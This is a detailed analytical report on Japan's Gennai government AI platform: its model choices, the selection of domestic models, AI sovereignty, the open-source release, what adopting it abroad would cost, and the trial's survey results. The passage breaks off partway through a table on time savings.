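Nova Lite is a small, cheap model. Among Anthropic's Claude models, Haiku is faster and less capable than Sonnet. The Digital Agency's September slides omit Sonnet 4.5 but still carry the date March 2026, so the agency may have withdrawn that model or just shortened a footnote.

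These lists cover only the chat application. Officials could also use Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the translator for seven languages, and in Gennai's first months they had a tool based on Google's Gemini. In slides for its AI advisory board, the Digital Agency (2026) listed this "Gemini Playground" among the ten applications tried by the most staff between May and July 2025. It searched the web before answering, so it could cover recent news that the ordinary chat missed. By the end of May 2026, the agency's list of applications no longer included the name. The agency does not publish which models most of the other applications use.

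### What OpenAI supplies

On 2 October 2025 OpenAI (2025), the American company behind ChatGPT, announced a "strategic collaboration" with the Digital Agency. It described Gennai as a new tool "powered by OpenAI's advanced AI technology", but the agency's staff had already been using Gennai for five months, and the agency's list from the following month includes no OpenAI model.

The agency seems to have promised something narrower. AiSeek's *デジタル庁、職員向け「源内」にOpenAIの最先端LLMを活用したサービスを追加へ* (2026) reports that the agency decided to add one service using an OpenAI model to Gennai, for the Digital Agency's own staff. The agency and OpenAI would only explore whether to jointly develop applications for other government bodies. AiSeek's summaries are machine-written, and this one is dated November 2026 although it appears to restate the October 2025 announcement. Still, its account fits the model lists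 much better than "powered by" does.

It is unclear whether officials ever received the service. OpenAI's model does not appear in the chat list. It could have been a separate application, as Gemini was, but no application on the May 2026 list carries OpenAI's name. Security assessment may have been an obstacle, since in October 2025 OpenAI had only promised to pursue ISMAP certification.

In the announcement, OpenAI also backed extending the Hiroshima AI Process to governments and companies in Asia and emerging economies. Japan launched the process, a set of guidelines and codes of conduct for advanced AI, through the G7 group of rich democracies. This cooperation on AI governance does not commit either side to supplying Gennai abroad.

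### Finding Japanese models

Digital Minister Matsumoto announced on 2 December 2025 that Gennai would offer PLaMo Translate and that the agency would invite other Japanese companies and research institutes to submit models.

PLaMo Translate is the clearest example of a Japanese model in everyday use in Gennai. According to the Digital Agency, Preferred Networks designed and trained it entirely in Japan, without building on a foreign model, and it handles the vocabulary of government documents well. It runs inside the Government Cloud and sends no data outside. But it translates only between Japanese and English, so it cannot replace Claude for drafting, research or analysis.

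The open call ran until the end of January 2026. The Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026) reproduces its conditions. A model had to run on the Government Cloud, so that officials could use it with level 2 information, and its maker had to supply benchmark results comparing it with leading foreign models. Small models and models specialised in one field of administration were also eligible. The agency was considering paying for the computing during the free first year.

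The agency also asked each company how it had collected its training data and kept out pirated material. Applicants had to state whether they had built their model from scratch or started from someone else's. A model that counts as "domestic" in this programme can therefore be based on a foreign one.

Each applicant then took an online test. The agency prepared 50 questions, which the company first saw during the session, and agency staff watched the model answer them. Some of the published sample questions contain traps. One asks for the main provisions of a nonexistent 2018 "Tokyo Digital Security Treaty" to see whether the model invents them. Another asks which nationality is most prone to laziness. A third asks what is wrong with restricting ice cream sales to prevent drownings because the two rise together. The test also has straightforward questions on administrative appeals and Japanese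 grammar, and a category on Japanese history and the government's official positions.

Such a test can expose a bad model, but it can't reliably rank several decent ones. The agency drew different questions at random for each company, so one may have had an easier set. With only 50 questions, a model that got 40 right would also have a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

### Seven models, then five

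The agency announced its selection on 6 March 2026. One of the chosen firms, Customer Cloud (2026), listed all seven models in a press release. By late May the agency had signed contracts for only five.

| Company | Selected in March | Contract in May | Announced for SAKURA Cloud in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTT Data | tsuzumi 2 | tsuzumi 2 | Yes |
| Fujitsu | Takane 32B | Takane 32B | Yes |
| Preferred Networks | PLaMo 2.0 Prime | PLaMo 2.0 Prime | Yes |
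| NEC | cotomi v3 | cotomi v3 | No |
| SoftBank | Sarashina2 mini | Sarashina3 mini | No |
| KDDI and ELYZA | Llama-3.1-ELYZA-JP-70B | None | No |
| Customer Cloud | CC Gov-LLM | None | No |

There is no known public explanation for the two missing contracts. The KDDI and ELYZA model derives from Llama, a family of models from the American company Meta. The agency knew this when it selected the model, which makes the foreign origin a less likely reason for dropping it. KDDI also kept its separate contract to support Gennai's users. SoftBank replaced its entry with a newer version between March and May.

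A model's nationality is an imperfect guide to how much Japan depends on the firm that made it, as Llama shows. Meta publishes Llama for others to download, so a Japanese company that has adapted a copy can keep running it on its own computers even if Meta stops releasing new versions. Anthropic does not publish Claude in this way, so Japan would have no copy to run if Anthropic withdrew it.

### The trial on a Japanese cloud

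On 10 July 2026 the Digital Agency announced that three of the five models would run on SAKURA Cloud. This would be the government's first use of a Japanese service within the Government Cloud. SAKURA had met the technical requirements on 27 March, according to eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026). The agency did not announce where the NEC and SoftBank models would run, but the terms of the call required them to run somewhere on the Government Cloud.

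The agency planned several rounds of testing between September and November, at its own offices and at several ministries. An official enters a request in the chat application, receives unlabeled answers in random order from different models, including Claude and Japanese models, and picks the better one. Hiding the models' names should keep loyalty to a famous brand or to domestic industry from affecting the choice.

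But officials may prefer a polished answer that contains a mistake over a clumsy but correct one. As eWeek pointed out, preference alone cannot establish which model is more accurate or cheaper. The agency also intended to assess reliability and cost, but when the tests were about to begin, it had not published the number of participants, the tasks, or a method for counting errors. The three models also run on a new cloud, so a slow reply might be caused by the model or by SAKURA's computers. The results will help other buyers only if the agency separates the two.

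The government also wants the agency to use the tests to learn during fiscal 2026 what each model does well and whether its answers lean towards particular values, and then to develop criteria for choosing among the models.

### From free trial to paid contract

The Digital Agency published its *(Advance Notice) Call for Applications for Domestic Large Language Models (LLMs)* on 29 May 2026. In September it said it planned to open the call in November, run evaluation tests, and buy good Japanese models for use in fiscal 2027. It had also promised to publish a summary of the trial's results in winter 2026.

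On 2 December, the Digital Agency's English page on Gennai listed neither results nor a November call, and it had no entry later than 30 October. The agency may have opened the call only on a Japanese page, and the results, due in winter, were not yet late. There is still no public evidence on whether officials prefer the Japanese models to Claude, and no purchase has been confirmed.

Sekiguchi (2026), in *Japan government AI trial puts vendor know-how safeguards in focus*, reported for MLex, a regulatory news service, that procurement was beginning to cover a model's development history, the legality of its training data and the protection of confidential information, as well as performance. On 12 June, the government also revised its guideline on buying generative AI, according to Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines*.

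The agency chooses models on merit, whether Japanese or foreign. Its criteria include accuracy, safety, legal knowledge, reasoning, handling of long documents and avoidance of invented facts. The government has also promised to buy Japanese models "actively" from fiscal 2027 to strengthen the domestic industry. Both commitments can be met if a Japanese model matches Claude at some useful task, as PLaMo Translate may. If none does, the agency will have to decide how much quality to give up for a Japanese supplier, or whether to pay for Japanese models that officials seldom select.

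### What the government means by AI sovereignty

In July 2026 the Cabinet approved two plans that explain the idea. The AI Basic Plan asks only that Japan not rely too heavily on particular companies or models. The Priority Plan for the Realization of a Digital Society is more exact, and sets three conditions for each of four layers: data, computing, models and operation. (The Digital Agency's slides date this plan to July 2025, evidently a misprint, since the text describes Gennai as already in use across the ministries.)

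The three conditions are autonomy (roughly, Japan makes its own decisions about each layer), substitutability, and resistance to being cut off. A system can meet the second condition without meeting the third. For example, a ministry might be able to replace a model with a rival within six months, which makes the model substitutable, but if the ministry's work halts in the meantime, the system does not resist a cut-off.

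*AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), a May policy paper from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, describes a shift from "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty". "Sovereign AI" generally means AI that a country builds and owns. "AI sovereignty", as the Cabinet uses it, means keeping a choice, which doesn't require Japan to make everything itself. This definition suits a country with good engineers but no model that clearly rivals the American ones. It also makes success harder to judge, because there is no agreed threshold for depending "too heavily" on others.

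### How Gennai measures up

Japan has fairly good control over Gennai's data. Ministries own their manuals and past decisions, and the agency's contracts and its requirement that data be processed inside Japan limit what suppliers can do with officials' work. A skill is also a plain document that officials could give to a different model, although they would have to test it again. But much of this data passes through the services of American companies, which are subject to American law wherever their computers are. The government still planned to write criteria for which data officials may handle with which systems, and to base its rules for buying models on those criteria.

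Dependence on foreign firms is a bigger weakness in computing than in models. Four of the five Government Cloud providers are American. The agency has not published how much of Gennai runs on each, but it gave SAKURA its first role only in July 2026. SAKURA gives Japan an alternative for running some models, but nobody has shown publicly that it could run the whole system for 180,000 officials if the American clouds became unavailable. Moving a working system to another cloud also takes far longer than switching models.

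Officials can choose among several models, but switching does not necessarily make Gennai less dependent on foreign firms. An official who dislikes an answer from Claude Sonnet can switch to Claude Haiku, but Anthropic supplies both. Switching to Nova Lite replaces Anthropic with Amazon, but it means using a lighter model. Because the agency keeps all processing within the Government Cloud, access to Claude requires Anthropic to keep offering the model and the cloud company to keep hosting it. The Japanese models could eventually provide a real alternative, but they were still being tested in 2026.

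Japan has the most control over Gennai's operation. The agency's own staff write most of the applications, decide which models to offer, and track use, cost and breakdowns. The main contractors for building and supporting Gennai, NTT Data and KDDI, are Japanese. But the government lacks a dependable way to respond when a supplier fails. In fiscal 2027 it plans to start building software that would pick a Japanese or foreign model for each task, weighing cost against difficulty and urgency, and allow a switch to a substitute if a provider's service broke down or the provider left the market. Until the software is ready, officials can select another chat model by hand, but developers would have to adapt and retest the other applications.

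Whether Gennai is an example of AI sovereignty therefore depends largely on whether one measures its dependence by company or by country. Most of the problems a ministry is likely to face come from a single company, such as an outage, a price increase or the retirement of an old model. Access to several models is a sensible protection against all of these, and it strengthens the agency's bargaining position. By the first measure, Gennai already has part of what the government wants, and its loosely coupled design makes the rest achievable.

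Besides its concern about companies, the government warned in the Priority Plan against dependence on particular countries, which it said could leave Japan in a subordinate position. If the US government restricted advanced AI services, the restrictions could affect Anthropic, Amazon and the other American cloud companies together. There is no sign of this, and it would be a drastic step against a close ally, but protection against being cut off is meant for such unlikely events. If it happened, Japan could fall back on PLaMo Translate and whatever else it could run on SAKURA Cloud. By the government's own standard, Gennai in 2026 is still largely a plan for AI sovereignty.

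### What this means for an offer to other states

Another government that adopted Gennai could gain a system in which models are replaceable, which is useful for a ministry that would otherwise buy a complete product from one vendor. It would still need to obtain the models. If it chose the ones that Japanese officials use most readily, it would have to negotiate its own terms with American suppliers and find out whether they could process requests within its borders. Copying the software would not reproduce Japan's safeguards, because they come from its contracts and the location of the computers.

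Japanese models could be valuable as a second source of supply for a government wary of relying on the United States or China alone, but they would still be foreign. Japan's main argument for them is that they fit Japanese vocabulary and respect Japanese culture and values, which a ministry in Jakarta or Hanoi could cite as a reason not to buy them. The five contracts from May cover trial use by Japanese officials, and the agency has published no terms for use by anyone else. Its planned kit for running models on SAKURA Cloud does not include the models themselves.

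Japan's method of choosing models may be more useful to other countries than the models themselves. Without running Gennai, a ministry in another country could write its own 50 questions, replacing those on the Meiji Restoration with questions on its own history and law. Its officials could then compare the answers, without knowing which model wrote each one, before the ministry signed anything. To make the results useful, it should give every company the same questions and count factual errors as well as preferences. A government that can test models itself and has at least two acceptable suppliers from different countries is more independent than one that has only installed Gennai's website.

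## What could another government receive, and what would it have to build itself?

Another government can already download Gennai's website and three of its applications for free. From about February 2027 it should also be able to get the agent tools and the software that Japan uses to run Gennai for many ministries at once. It would still have to find its own models, documents, cloud services and support staff.

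### The April 2026 release

The Digital Agency published the first version on 24 April 2026 on GitHub, a site where developers share code. One collection of files contains the website and instructions for building it. Another contains three items for building applications, each on a different American cloud:

- **Amazon Web Services (AWS):** a template for applications that search administrative documents. Its folder is named after query expansion, a technique in which a model turns one question into several searches.
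- **Microsoft Azure:** a template for applications that use a language model the organisation runs itself.
- **Google Cloud:** a working version of Lawsy, the legal research application. It takes its statutes from e-Gov, the Japanese government's online law database.

Only Lawsy is close to a finished product, because developers have to supply the documents or the model for the two templates. The website also has some general tools, such as image generation, but the release is only a small part of Gennai.

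Most of the code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it if they keep the copyright notice, but offers no warranty. The accompanying documents are free to reuse with credit. However, the Digital Agency says some files that set up or run parts of the website on AWS came from an Amazon programme and carry Amazon's own licence, which allows their use only with Amazon's services. In *Gennai OSS*, an analysis for a Japanese non-profit, Yokota (2026) advises adopters to check these exceptions before changing anything. A government that wanted to run the website on another company's cloud would have to replace those files and rewrite much of the set-up code around them.

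The agency has issued separate trademark and brand guidelines for the name and logo, so a foreign ministry that called its own version "GENAI" would need to read those as well as the code licence.

The Digital Agency says it will fix vulnerabilities and do other necessary work "for the time being", but it doesn't guarantee permanent maintenance and may stop publishing the code. If it stops, anyone who has already downloaded a copy could keep using it but would get no further fixes from Japan.

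Outsiders also have little influence over the official version. The agency accepts reports of critical problems only, such as data loss, outages, exposed personal information or barriers that completely shut out some users, and it does not promise to fix them all. Through the same channel, it does not answer questions about how to use the software, and it does not take feature requests or accept code from others. If a ministry in Hanoi added Vietnamese menus, it could not ask the agency to include them in the next release, so its own developers would have to adapt them to each update.

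The agency answers technical questions from companies that are considering Gennai-based services for Japanese local governments, but it has announced nothing similar for foreign governments. In May 2026 the website's set-up guides were only in Japanese, though the agency planned English ones. Machine translation is now good enough to make this a minor obstacle.

### What version 2.0 should add

The agency previewed the next version on 25 August 2026 at an online briefing for industry, government and anyone else interested. Half of the 90-minute briefing was for questions, according to the Digital Agency's *Online Briefing on the Plan for Government AI GENAI Ver. 2.0* (2026). The table shows the plan as the agency described it in September, with a warning that the contents could change.

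| Part of Gennai | April 2026 | Version 2.0 | What the agency keeps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Yes | Yes, with better accessibility, team functions and rules for keeping logs | Nothing listed |
| Agent Chat | No | Yes | Nothing listed |
| Gennai Kobo | No | Yes | Nothing listed |
| Management system for many organisations | No | Yes | Nothing listed |
| Usage dashboard | No | Yes, including its design and the logs it needs | The Japanese government's own usage records |
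| Skill marketplace | No | Planned, but still being designed | Skills and data made by officials |
| Kit for running models on SAKURA internet's cloud | No | Yes | The models |
| Applications | Some | Some, not yet chosen | The rest |
| Government data sets | No | No | All of them |

The agent tools are the largest addition. Kobo gives each user a personal server on which an organisation can set up network security and a few starting skills. The free code would supply the workspace and controls, but the adopting government would pay for the model and, if it used Kobo, a server for each user.

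The management system may be more useful to another government than the agents. The agency uses it to run Gennai for many organisations and says small installations don't need it. With it, a national digital agency in Southeast Asia could run one installation for all its ministries instead of leaving each to build its own.

Japan is withholding the data sets because sharing them would mean clearing copyright and then having to keep updating, replacing and deleting material in every copy. Another country's ministry would lose little, since it has few uses for old Japanese gazettes. It might have more use for the skills that Japanese officials wrote for AI agents, because even a skill written for a Japanese subsidy could show how to set out checks and exceptions for an agent.

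Yokota warns that organisations can't necessarily obtain what they see demonstrated. That warning still applied in early December, when the agency's English page on Gennai listed no release of version 2.0.

### Who has reused the code?

In September the agency said working examples of the published code already existed, but it named no users and gave no results. Yokota's October analysis does not report the cost or performance of any independent installation either.

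GitHub's figures give only a hint of how many people have built a service with the code. By 20 May, the website's code had 495 stars, which are similar to bookmarks, and 36 forks, which are copies that others can develop separately. By 21 May, the Digital Agency's applications had 310 stars and 31 forks. Some of these users may have built a service, but developers can also fork code just to read it. The August briefing drew 178 survey replies, so there is some interest within Japan.

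A government can also use the code without installing it. The agency suggests that public bodies refer to it when they write specifications for buying an AI system. A ministry in Manila, for example, could require bidders to match Gennai's team management and its open connection for new applications, and then buy a different system. This may become a common use of the release, but there would be little public evidence of it.

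### Hosted in Japan or run at home

Japanese ministries can use Gennai in two ways. Under the "Digital Agency host" method, the Digital Agency hosts the system and provides it to them as a cloud service. Under the "self-run" method, a ministry takes the published code, prepares its own environment and runs the system on its own responsibility. The agency has not offered either method to foreign governments, but both show what such an offer could involve.

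Hosting would be the easier of the two for a ministry with few engineers, and could give it a wide choice of models. According to the Digital Agency (2025), the Government Cloud could provide models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Cohere in October 2025, with all processing inside Japan, although Gennai's own chat application uses few of them.

Japanese ministries are reassured by rules that keep their data in Japan under Japanese law. For another government, the same rules would mean storing internal papers in Japan, subject to Japanese law and in the care of Japanese officials. Holding its own encryption keys would only partly solve this problem, because the keys protect only stored files.

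The two governments would also need a new agreement on legal responsibility. It would have to cover who repairs the damage, who pays and which courts can hear a dispute if Gennai leaks a draft budget or stops working during a flood. The domestic arrangement offers little guidance because the agency and its users belong to the same state. Running costs would also be hard to estimate without a price for foreign users.

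A ministry that ran its own copy of Gennai could keep its data in its own country, under that country's law. It would also be responsible for every failure, with no warranty from the Digital Agency, and would pay directly for its cloud services, models and engineers.

The agency's experience with Japanese local governments suggests how hard a connection between states could be. In September it listed the technical problems of linking local systems with central ones:

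- Local governments use separate networks with their own security restrictions, including LGWAN, a closed network that connects them.
- When something fails, it can be difficult to locate the fault and decide whose job it is to fix it.
- Security policies, secrecy grades and login systems differ.
- Data needs common formats and rules on who may see it.
- Central and local bodies need a consistent way to judge the quality and safety of several models.
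- If one body provides the models, someone has to divide the bill.

These problems all arise within one country and one language, and most would be worse if Japan hosted the service for the Indonesian or Thai government. They are weaker evidence against a copy that another government runs itself, because that government would not have to share a network or a bill with Japan. It would still have to fit Gennai to its own logins and secrecy rules.

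For many countries, it would be more practical than either of these for the government's digital agency, or a company it hires, to host Gennai inside the country for all ministries. Data would stay under national law, and a small ministry would not need its own cloud engineers. Version 2.0's management system is well suited to this arrangement.

### An illustration: a labour ministry in Thailand

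Suppose Thailand's labour ministry decided to run its own copy of Gennai for 5,000 officials after the release of version 2.0. There is no sign that Thailand plans to do this.

Most of Gennai's web interface would transfer, since Thai officials also need teams, permissions and a list of applications. A local software company could translate the menus and help pages. It should then test the pages with disabled users. The agency's accessibility team found problems that remain in the published version, and longer or shorter Thai text could create others.

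Lawsy's method for searching statutes would transfer, but its connection to e-Gov would be useless for Thai law. The ministry would need the current text of every relevant statute, divided into sections and marked with amendment dates. Thai official documents count years in the Buddhist era, in which 2026 is 2569, so a program that misread the calendar could select the wrong version of a law. Thai, like Japanese, has no spaces between words, but the search program would need a different tool to divide the text. The government office that keeps the laws could supply them, search engineers could adapt the code, and lawyers would have to write test questions and check the answers.

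Another government would receive very little for searching parliamentary records. The application that searches past answers in the Diet was not in the April release, and the agency has not said which applications version 2.0 will include. A Thai labour ministry could use the AWS template to search Thai parliamentary minutes if parliament's staff supplied them in a usable form. But it should first find out whether its officials need this, since it might gain more from a tool for handling workers' complaints.

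The Digital Agency has seen needs differ in the same way inside Japan, and concluded that central and local government need different sets of applications. Its applications for parliamentary answers and central government travel expenses are of little use to a city office, which deals mainly with residents' services, care, local taxes, schools and disasters. The agency advises local governments to start by identifying the work they lack staff for, and a ministry in another country could sensibly do the same.

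**Translation.** Gennai's Japanese-English translator, PLaMo Translate, would not help with Thai, and the ministry would need permission from its owner, Preferred Networks, to use it at all. Gennai's other translator does not support Thai. A developer could fairly quickly set up a page that uses a general-purpose model to translate into Thai. Checking that it uses the right legal terms would take longer, and the ministry's own translators would be the best people to do it.

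**Identity system.** The website supports SAML, a widely used standard that lets staff sign in with an existing work account. If the ministry's login system also supports SAML, the IT department could connect the two and then enter its own teams and permissions. Administrators would need another way to prove their identity, because the Government Cloud verifies it with Japan's national ID card.

The ministry could run the website and the document-search template on AWS alone, but Lawsy would require either a second contract, this one with Google, or a substantial rewrite. Before signing, the ministry would have to check that Amazon offered the necessary services and suitable models from data centres in a country the ministry accepted. The kit for SAKURA's cloud would help only if the ministry was willing to process its data in Japan. Japan's ISMAP assessment would be useful background, but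 Thai authorities would still have to decide whether the service met their own security rules.

Software cannot transfer secrecy grades, and Thailand has its own. The ministry's security and legal staff would have to decide which documents officials could enter into the system. They could use the Gennai Standards as a first draft, but should not leave the decision to a contractor.

**Model fees.** Model providers charge by the token, a small piece of text. If 5,000 officials each made ten requests a day on 20 working days a month, they would make one million requests a month. If the average request used 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, at assumed prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the monthly bill would be $9,000 for input and $7,500 for output, or $16,500 in total.

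Agents could raise the cost sharply. If an agent takes 100 steps, with 20,000 tokens in and 500 out each time, one task would cost $6.75 at the same prices, as much as about 400 ordinary requests. If every official ran one such task a week, the ministry would pay about $135,000 a month on top of the chat bill. The true figure could be much lower, because providers often discount text that a model has just processed and cheaper models can handle many steps. But a ministry that budgeted for a chatbot and then switched on Agent Chat could face a much larger bill than it expected, so it would need the usage dashboard and spending limits from the start.

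Installing the code would probably be the easy part for the Thai ministry. Most of the work would be preparing Thai documents, testing the answers and agreeing on rules, and very little of that could be done in Tokyo.

### What is left to sell?

Companies could still charge for hosting, adaptation, training, support and security reviews. Public bodies in Europe already work with such firms. OpenForum Europe's *Open source software adoption and reuse in European local governments* examines five mature projects and treats service suppliers as one of three key groups, alongside public bodies and the communities that develop the software.

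Japan's spending is a rough guide to what another government might spend. The 4.4 billion yen supplementary budget for government AI comes to about 24,000 yen for each of the 180,000 officials in the trial. Besides KDDI's user support and NTT Data's work on the platform, the Digital Agency's list of projects includes usage surveys by the research firm Gartner and explanatory videos by the advertising agency Tokyu Agency. A smaller country could do without some of this, and it would not pay for Japanese gazettes or a tool for Diet answers. But the list has no separate item for cloud services or model fees, so the figure is not the full cost of running Gennai.

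At the August briefing, the agency asked companies to sell Gennai-based services to Japanese public bodies. It wants them to redesign procedures and build agents with officials, prepare specialised data and test cases, and link Gennai to ministries' existing databases. It also wants them to test agents for leaks and prompt injection, and to offer independent audits for high-risk work. A foreign government would need nearly all of these services, and it should buy the audit from a company that did not install the system.

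But the free licence gives Japanese companies no special right to this business. A firm in Bangkok could download the same code, and it would know Thai law, speak to officials in their own language and probably charge less. Amazon would earn fees from anyone who ran the website as published, whichever company installed it. The code alone will bring Japan very little money from abroad.

Another government would have to buy the experience of Japanese firms. KDDI's staff are learning what 180,000 officials ask for help with, and NTT Data's engineers are learning how to run the platform for that many users. The Digital Agency also has useful experience to share, some of it in a beginners' guide from March 2026 that covers security, prohibited uses and common questions. The agency's most valuable contribution would probably be the time of the people who wrote Gennai's applications, but Japan's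 own ministries need them during the trial.

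## What has the trial with 180,000 officials shown?

By early December 2026, the trial had shown that many officials use Gennai every week and are satisfied with it, but not how much time it saves. The main evidence is a survey that the Digital Agency published on 30 October. Fewer than half of the officials who replied used Gennai at least once a week. Of those who did, 71.7% were satisfied. The agency estimated that they saved an average of 1.83 hours a week, but that figure is based on the officials' own estimates.

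### How the trial works

The trial runs until March 2027 and covers 39 bodies, including ministries and their agencies, the Supreme Court and the secretariat of the House of Representatives. About 100,000 officials had access on 29 May. Another 80,000 or so were to follow, including staff at the nuclear regulator and regional tax offices.

According to the Digital Agency's May slides, each ministry must publicise Gennai to its staff and clarify the role of its Chief AI Officer in the trial. The table lists the agency's contractors, whose projects all end in March 2027.

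| Contractor | Task | Start |
|---|---|---|
| KDDI | Answers users' questions, runs practical sessions, promotes use and collects users' opinions | April 2026 |
| NTT Data | Develops and tests the platform | May 2026 |
| NTT Data | Builds and tests applications with the health ministry | April 2026 |
| NTT Docomo Business | Develops the tool for drafting parliamentary answers | April 2026 |
| Gartner Japan | Studies how officials use Gennai and supports the agency's team | April 2026 |
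| National Printing Bureau | Supplies official gazettes | April 2026 |
| TOPPAN | Collects and prepares other documents | May 2026 |
| Tokyu Agency | Makes explanatory videos | April 2026 |
| Not yet chosen in May | A tool for organising meetings and official travel | June 2026 |

KDDI's position is a little awkward because it has to get officials to use Gennai and create success stories, while also gathering material that will help the government decide whether to make Gennai a permanent shared platform. Gartner's separate study of usage may offset this, depending on how much of it the agency publishes.

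The 4.4 billion yen comes from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 and covers the whole Government AI programme, including the gazettes and the videos. The slides don't list amounts for individual contracts, so the cost of the trial alone is unknown. The budget is about 24,000 yen for each official covered, or 44,000 yen for each of the 100,000 who had access at the end of May.

### How many officials have access?

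The trial is meant to cover 180,000 officials. People can easily mistake this figure for the number who can open Gennai, or even the number who use it, and the agency's wording has sometimes added to the confusion.

The latest dated count of officials with access is 100,000, from 29 May. In July, the Digital Agency was still adding ministries and staff. Its September slides describe an environment that 180,000 officials have been able to use since May, but this conflicts with the agency's own schedule, and the slides give no new count. AiSeek's *デジタル庁、約18万人向けに国会答弁作成支援AIの試作版を提供* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that the agency offered its prototype for parliamentary answers to about 180,000 officials from 29 October. That suggests the rollout was almost complete, although the number may just repeat the target. A few days later, a Japanese news site still described access for all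 180,000 as a plan for fiscal 2026.

The true number in early December was therefore probably between 100,000 and 180,000, and likely nearer the higher figure. The number of officials who actually use Gennai is harder to determine. The agency tracks use on a dashboard and published detailed figures on its own staff's use in 2025, but the public evidence on use in the large trial comes from the survey.

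### What the agency's own staff did in 2025

About 950 Digital Agency staff tried Gennai between May and July 2025. They used it more than 65,000 times, or about 70 times each. But use varied widely. According to the agency, 184 people used it at least 100 times and 304 used it fewer than ten times.

Between 292 and 385 people used Gennai each week, or between a quarter and a third of the staff. The agency concluded that regular use had become established. The number of weekly users was fairly steady, but they made fewer requests over time. In the week of 26 May, 350 people made 6,907 requests, about 20 each. In the week of 21 July, 351 people made 3,916, about 11 each. The agency suggested several possible causes of such changes, including staff transfers, busy periods, a redesign of the website and users' growing skill. The decline isn't necessarily a bad sign, because officials who have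 learned to write better instructions may need fewer attempts.

In the agency's survey of 110 staff that summer, about 79% said Gennai made their work more efficient, and the average satisfaction score was 3.7 out of 5. But 80 of the 110 (73%) said they used Gennai daily or several times a week, more than twice the share of all staff who used it at all in the busiest week. Frequent users were evidently much more likely to answer the survey, which is a good reason to be careful with the results of the larger survey that followed.

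### What other ministries were already using

Ministries had already used AI before Gennai arrived. The Digital Agency's *2025年度第2回 各府省庁生成AIシステム定期報告概要* (2026), published in January, collected reports from 25 ministries and agencies. All had started using some generative AI system by the end of September 2025, and 17 had made one available throughout the organisation. That number had risen to 18 by the end of December, according to the agency's March update.

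The January survey also includes a figure of about 90%, which probably refers to the share of individual AI systems already in use, with the rest still planned. MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027* (2026) interpreted it as the share of agencies using generative AI, but all 25 agencies had already started using it.

The ministries reported no cases of harm or other risks materialising up to the end of December. This is mildly reassuring, but ministries can only report problems they notice, and they may never notice a subtle mistake in a briefing paper.

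When an official switches to Gennai from a ministry's own chatbot, the benefit of Gennai is only the difference between the two. A survey of what changed after Gennai arrived can easily overstate that benefit by counting things the older tool also did.

### Who answered the first survey

The agency ran its first survey of the large trial, a 22-question online form, from 21 August to 18 September 2026. *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (日本時事新聞, 2026) is the fullest account and draws on the agency's announcement and summary. By the time the results came out, Furukawa had replaced Matsumoto, whose plan to offer Gennai abroad had made the news in May, as the agency's minister.

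The agency received 6,439 replies, equal to about 3.6% of the officials the trial is meant to cover. 日本時事新聞 gives no response rate and says the published material does not show how well the respondents represent everyone else. About 62% of respondents worked in regional offices and the rest at ministry headquarters. Most held junior or middle ranks, and 8.1% were at section-chief level.

The replies on frequency of use were as follows:

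| How often officials used Gennai | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every day | 669 | 10.4% |
| Three or four times a week | 711 | 11.0% |
| Once or twice a week | 1,698 | 26.4% |
| Hardly ever | 1,687 | 26.2% |
| Registered but never used it | 325 | 5.0% |
| Not registered | 1,349 | 21.0% |

The agency's headline figure for low use, 31.2%, includes respondents who hardly ever used Gennai and those who had registered but never tried it, but leaves out the 1,349 who had not registered. With them included, 52% of respondents were not regular users.

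Many more non-users answered this survey than the one in 2025, so its results are probably less skewed towards enthusiasts. If enthusiasts were still more likely to reply, the true share of weekly users is below 48%. The account by 日本時事新聞 does not break down use by rank, so it is unclear whether section chiefs, half of whom had ignored Gennai at the Digital Agency, have started to lead by example as the Cabinet wanted.

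### Why some officials stay away

The agency asked the 3,361 officials who rarely or never used Gennai for their reasons, and they could give more than one. The most common reason, given by 1,166 officials, was that they did not know how to use it, while 994 said they regularly used a different AI service, 925 saw no need for Gennai in their work, and 547 said their type of work had no use for AI. Only 53 said that their superiors or organisation did not encourage using Gennai.

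Training could help the first group. The 994, who make up 15% of all respondents, differ because they already use AI but have chosen something else. Some may be using a system that their ministry bought earlier, and others a product built into their office software. The survey did not compare Gennai with those services, so it is unclear whether these officials would be better off using it.

Another 271 said they had no account, so low use partly reflects a rollout that was still under way in August and September, not only a lack of interest.

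### What regular users reported

The agency put its questions about satisfaction and time only to the 3,078 officials who used Gennai at least once a week. Of these, 16.0% were very satisfied, 55.7% were somewhat satisfied and 8.9% were dissatisfied to some degree. The officials who said they were satisfied make up about a third of all respondents, including those who were not asked.

Among weekly users, 54.4% had saved at least an hour a week, equal to about 26% of everyone who replied. Press reports have confused these two groups. Jiji Press, for example, wrote in *Generative AI Reduces Working Hours for Japan Govt Staff* (2026) that over half of "the respondents" had saved that much time.

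Officials mainly valued Gennai as a way to get started. Nearly half of the weekly users, 1,498 people, said they could produce a first draft faster and no longer had to start from nothing. About a third said they could learn an unfamiliar field faster, and a similar number said they could find what they needed in documents too long to read in full. However, 394 had noticed no particular improvement.

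The most common complaint, made by 949 users (31%), was that answers were inaccurate or unreliable. Users also reported spending time correcting or reworking the output (627) and being unsure what information they were allowed to enter (304), even though clear rules on confidential material were one of the main reasons for building Gennai. More than a third reported no problems.

Some of the written comments describe larger effects than the averages suggest. One respondent's office used to pay a contractor to write guidelines, which took six months to a year, but was now writing them itself in about three months. Another respondent could work while raising children without sacrificing family life. A few spent more time on a task because they could now aim for a higher standard, which would count as a loss in a measure of hours saved.

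Others worried that colleagues who could not or would not use AI would pass their work to those who could. The agency took this seriously enough to make "ways of working not at the mercy of AI" one of its three aims after the survey. AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026) reports that the agency also fears a growing productivity gap between the two groups.

### How the agency arrived at 1.83 hours

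The agency asked weekly users to choose a range for how much their working time had changed on the tasks for which they had introduced Gennai. It did not time their work. It then replaced most ranges with their midpoints and took the average. The table reconstructs this calculation from the published shares.

| Reported weekly change | Share of weekly users | Hours assumed | Contribution to the average |
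|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours or more saved | 3.2% | 10 | 0.32 |
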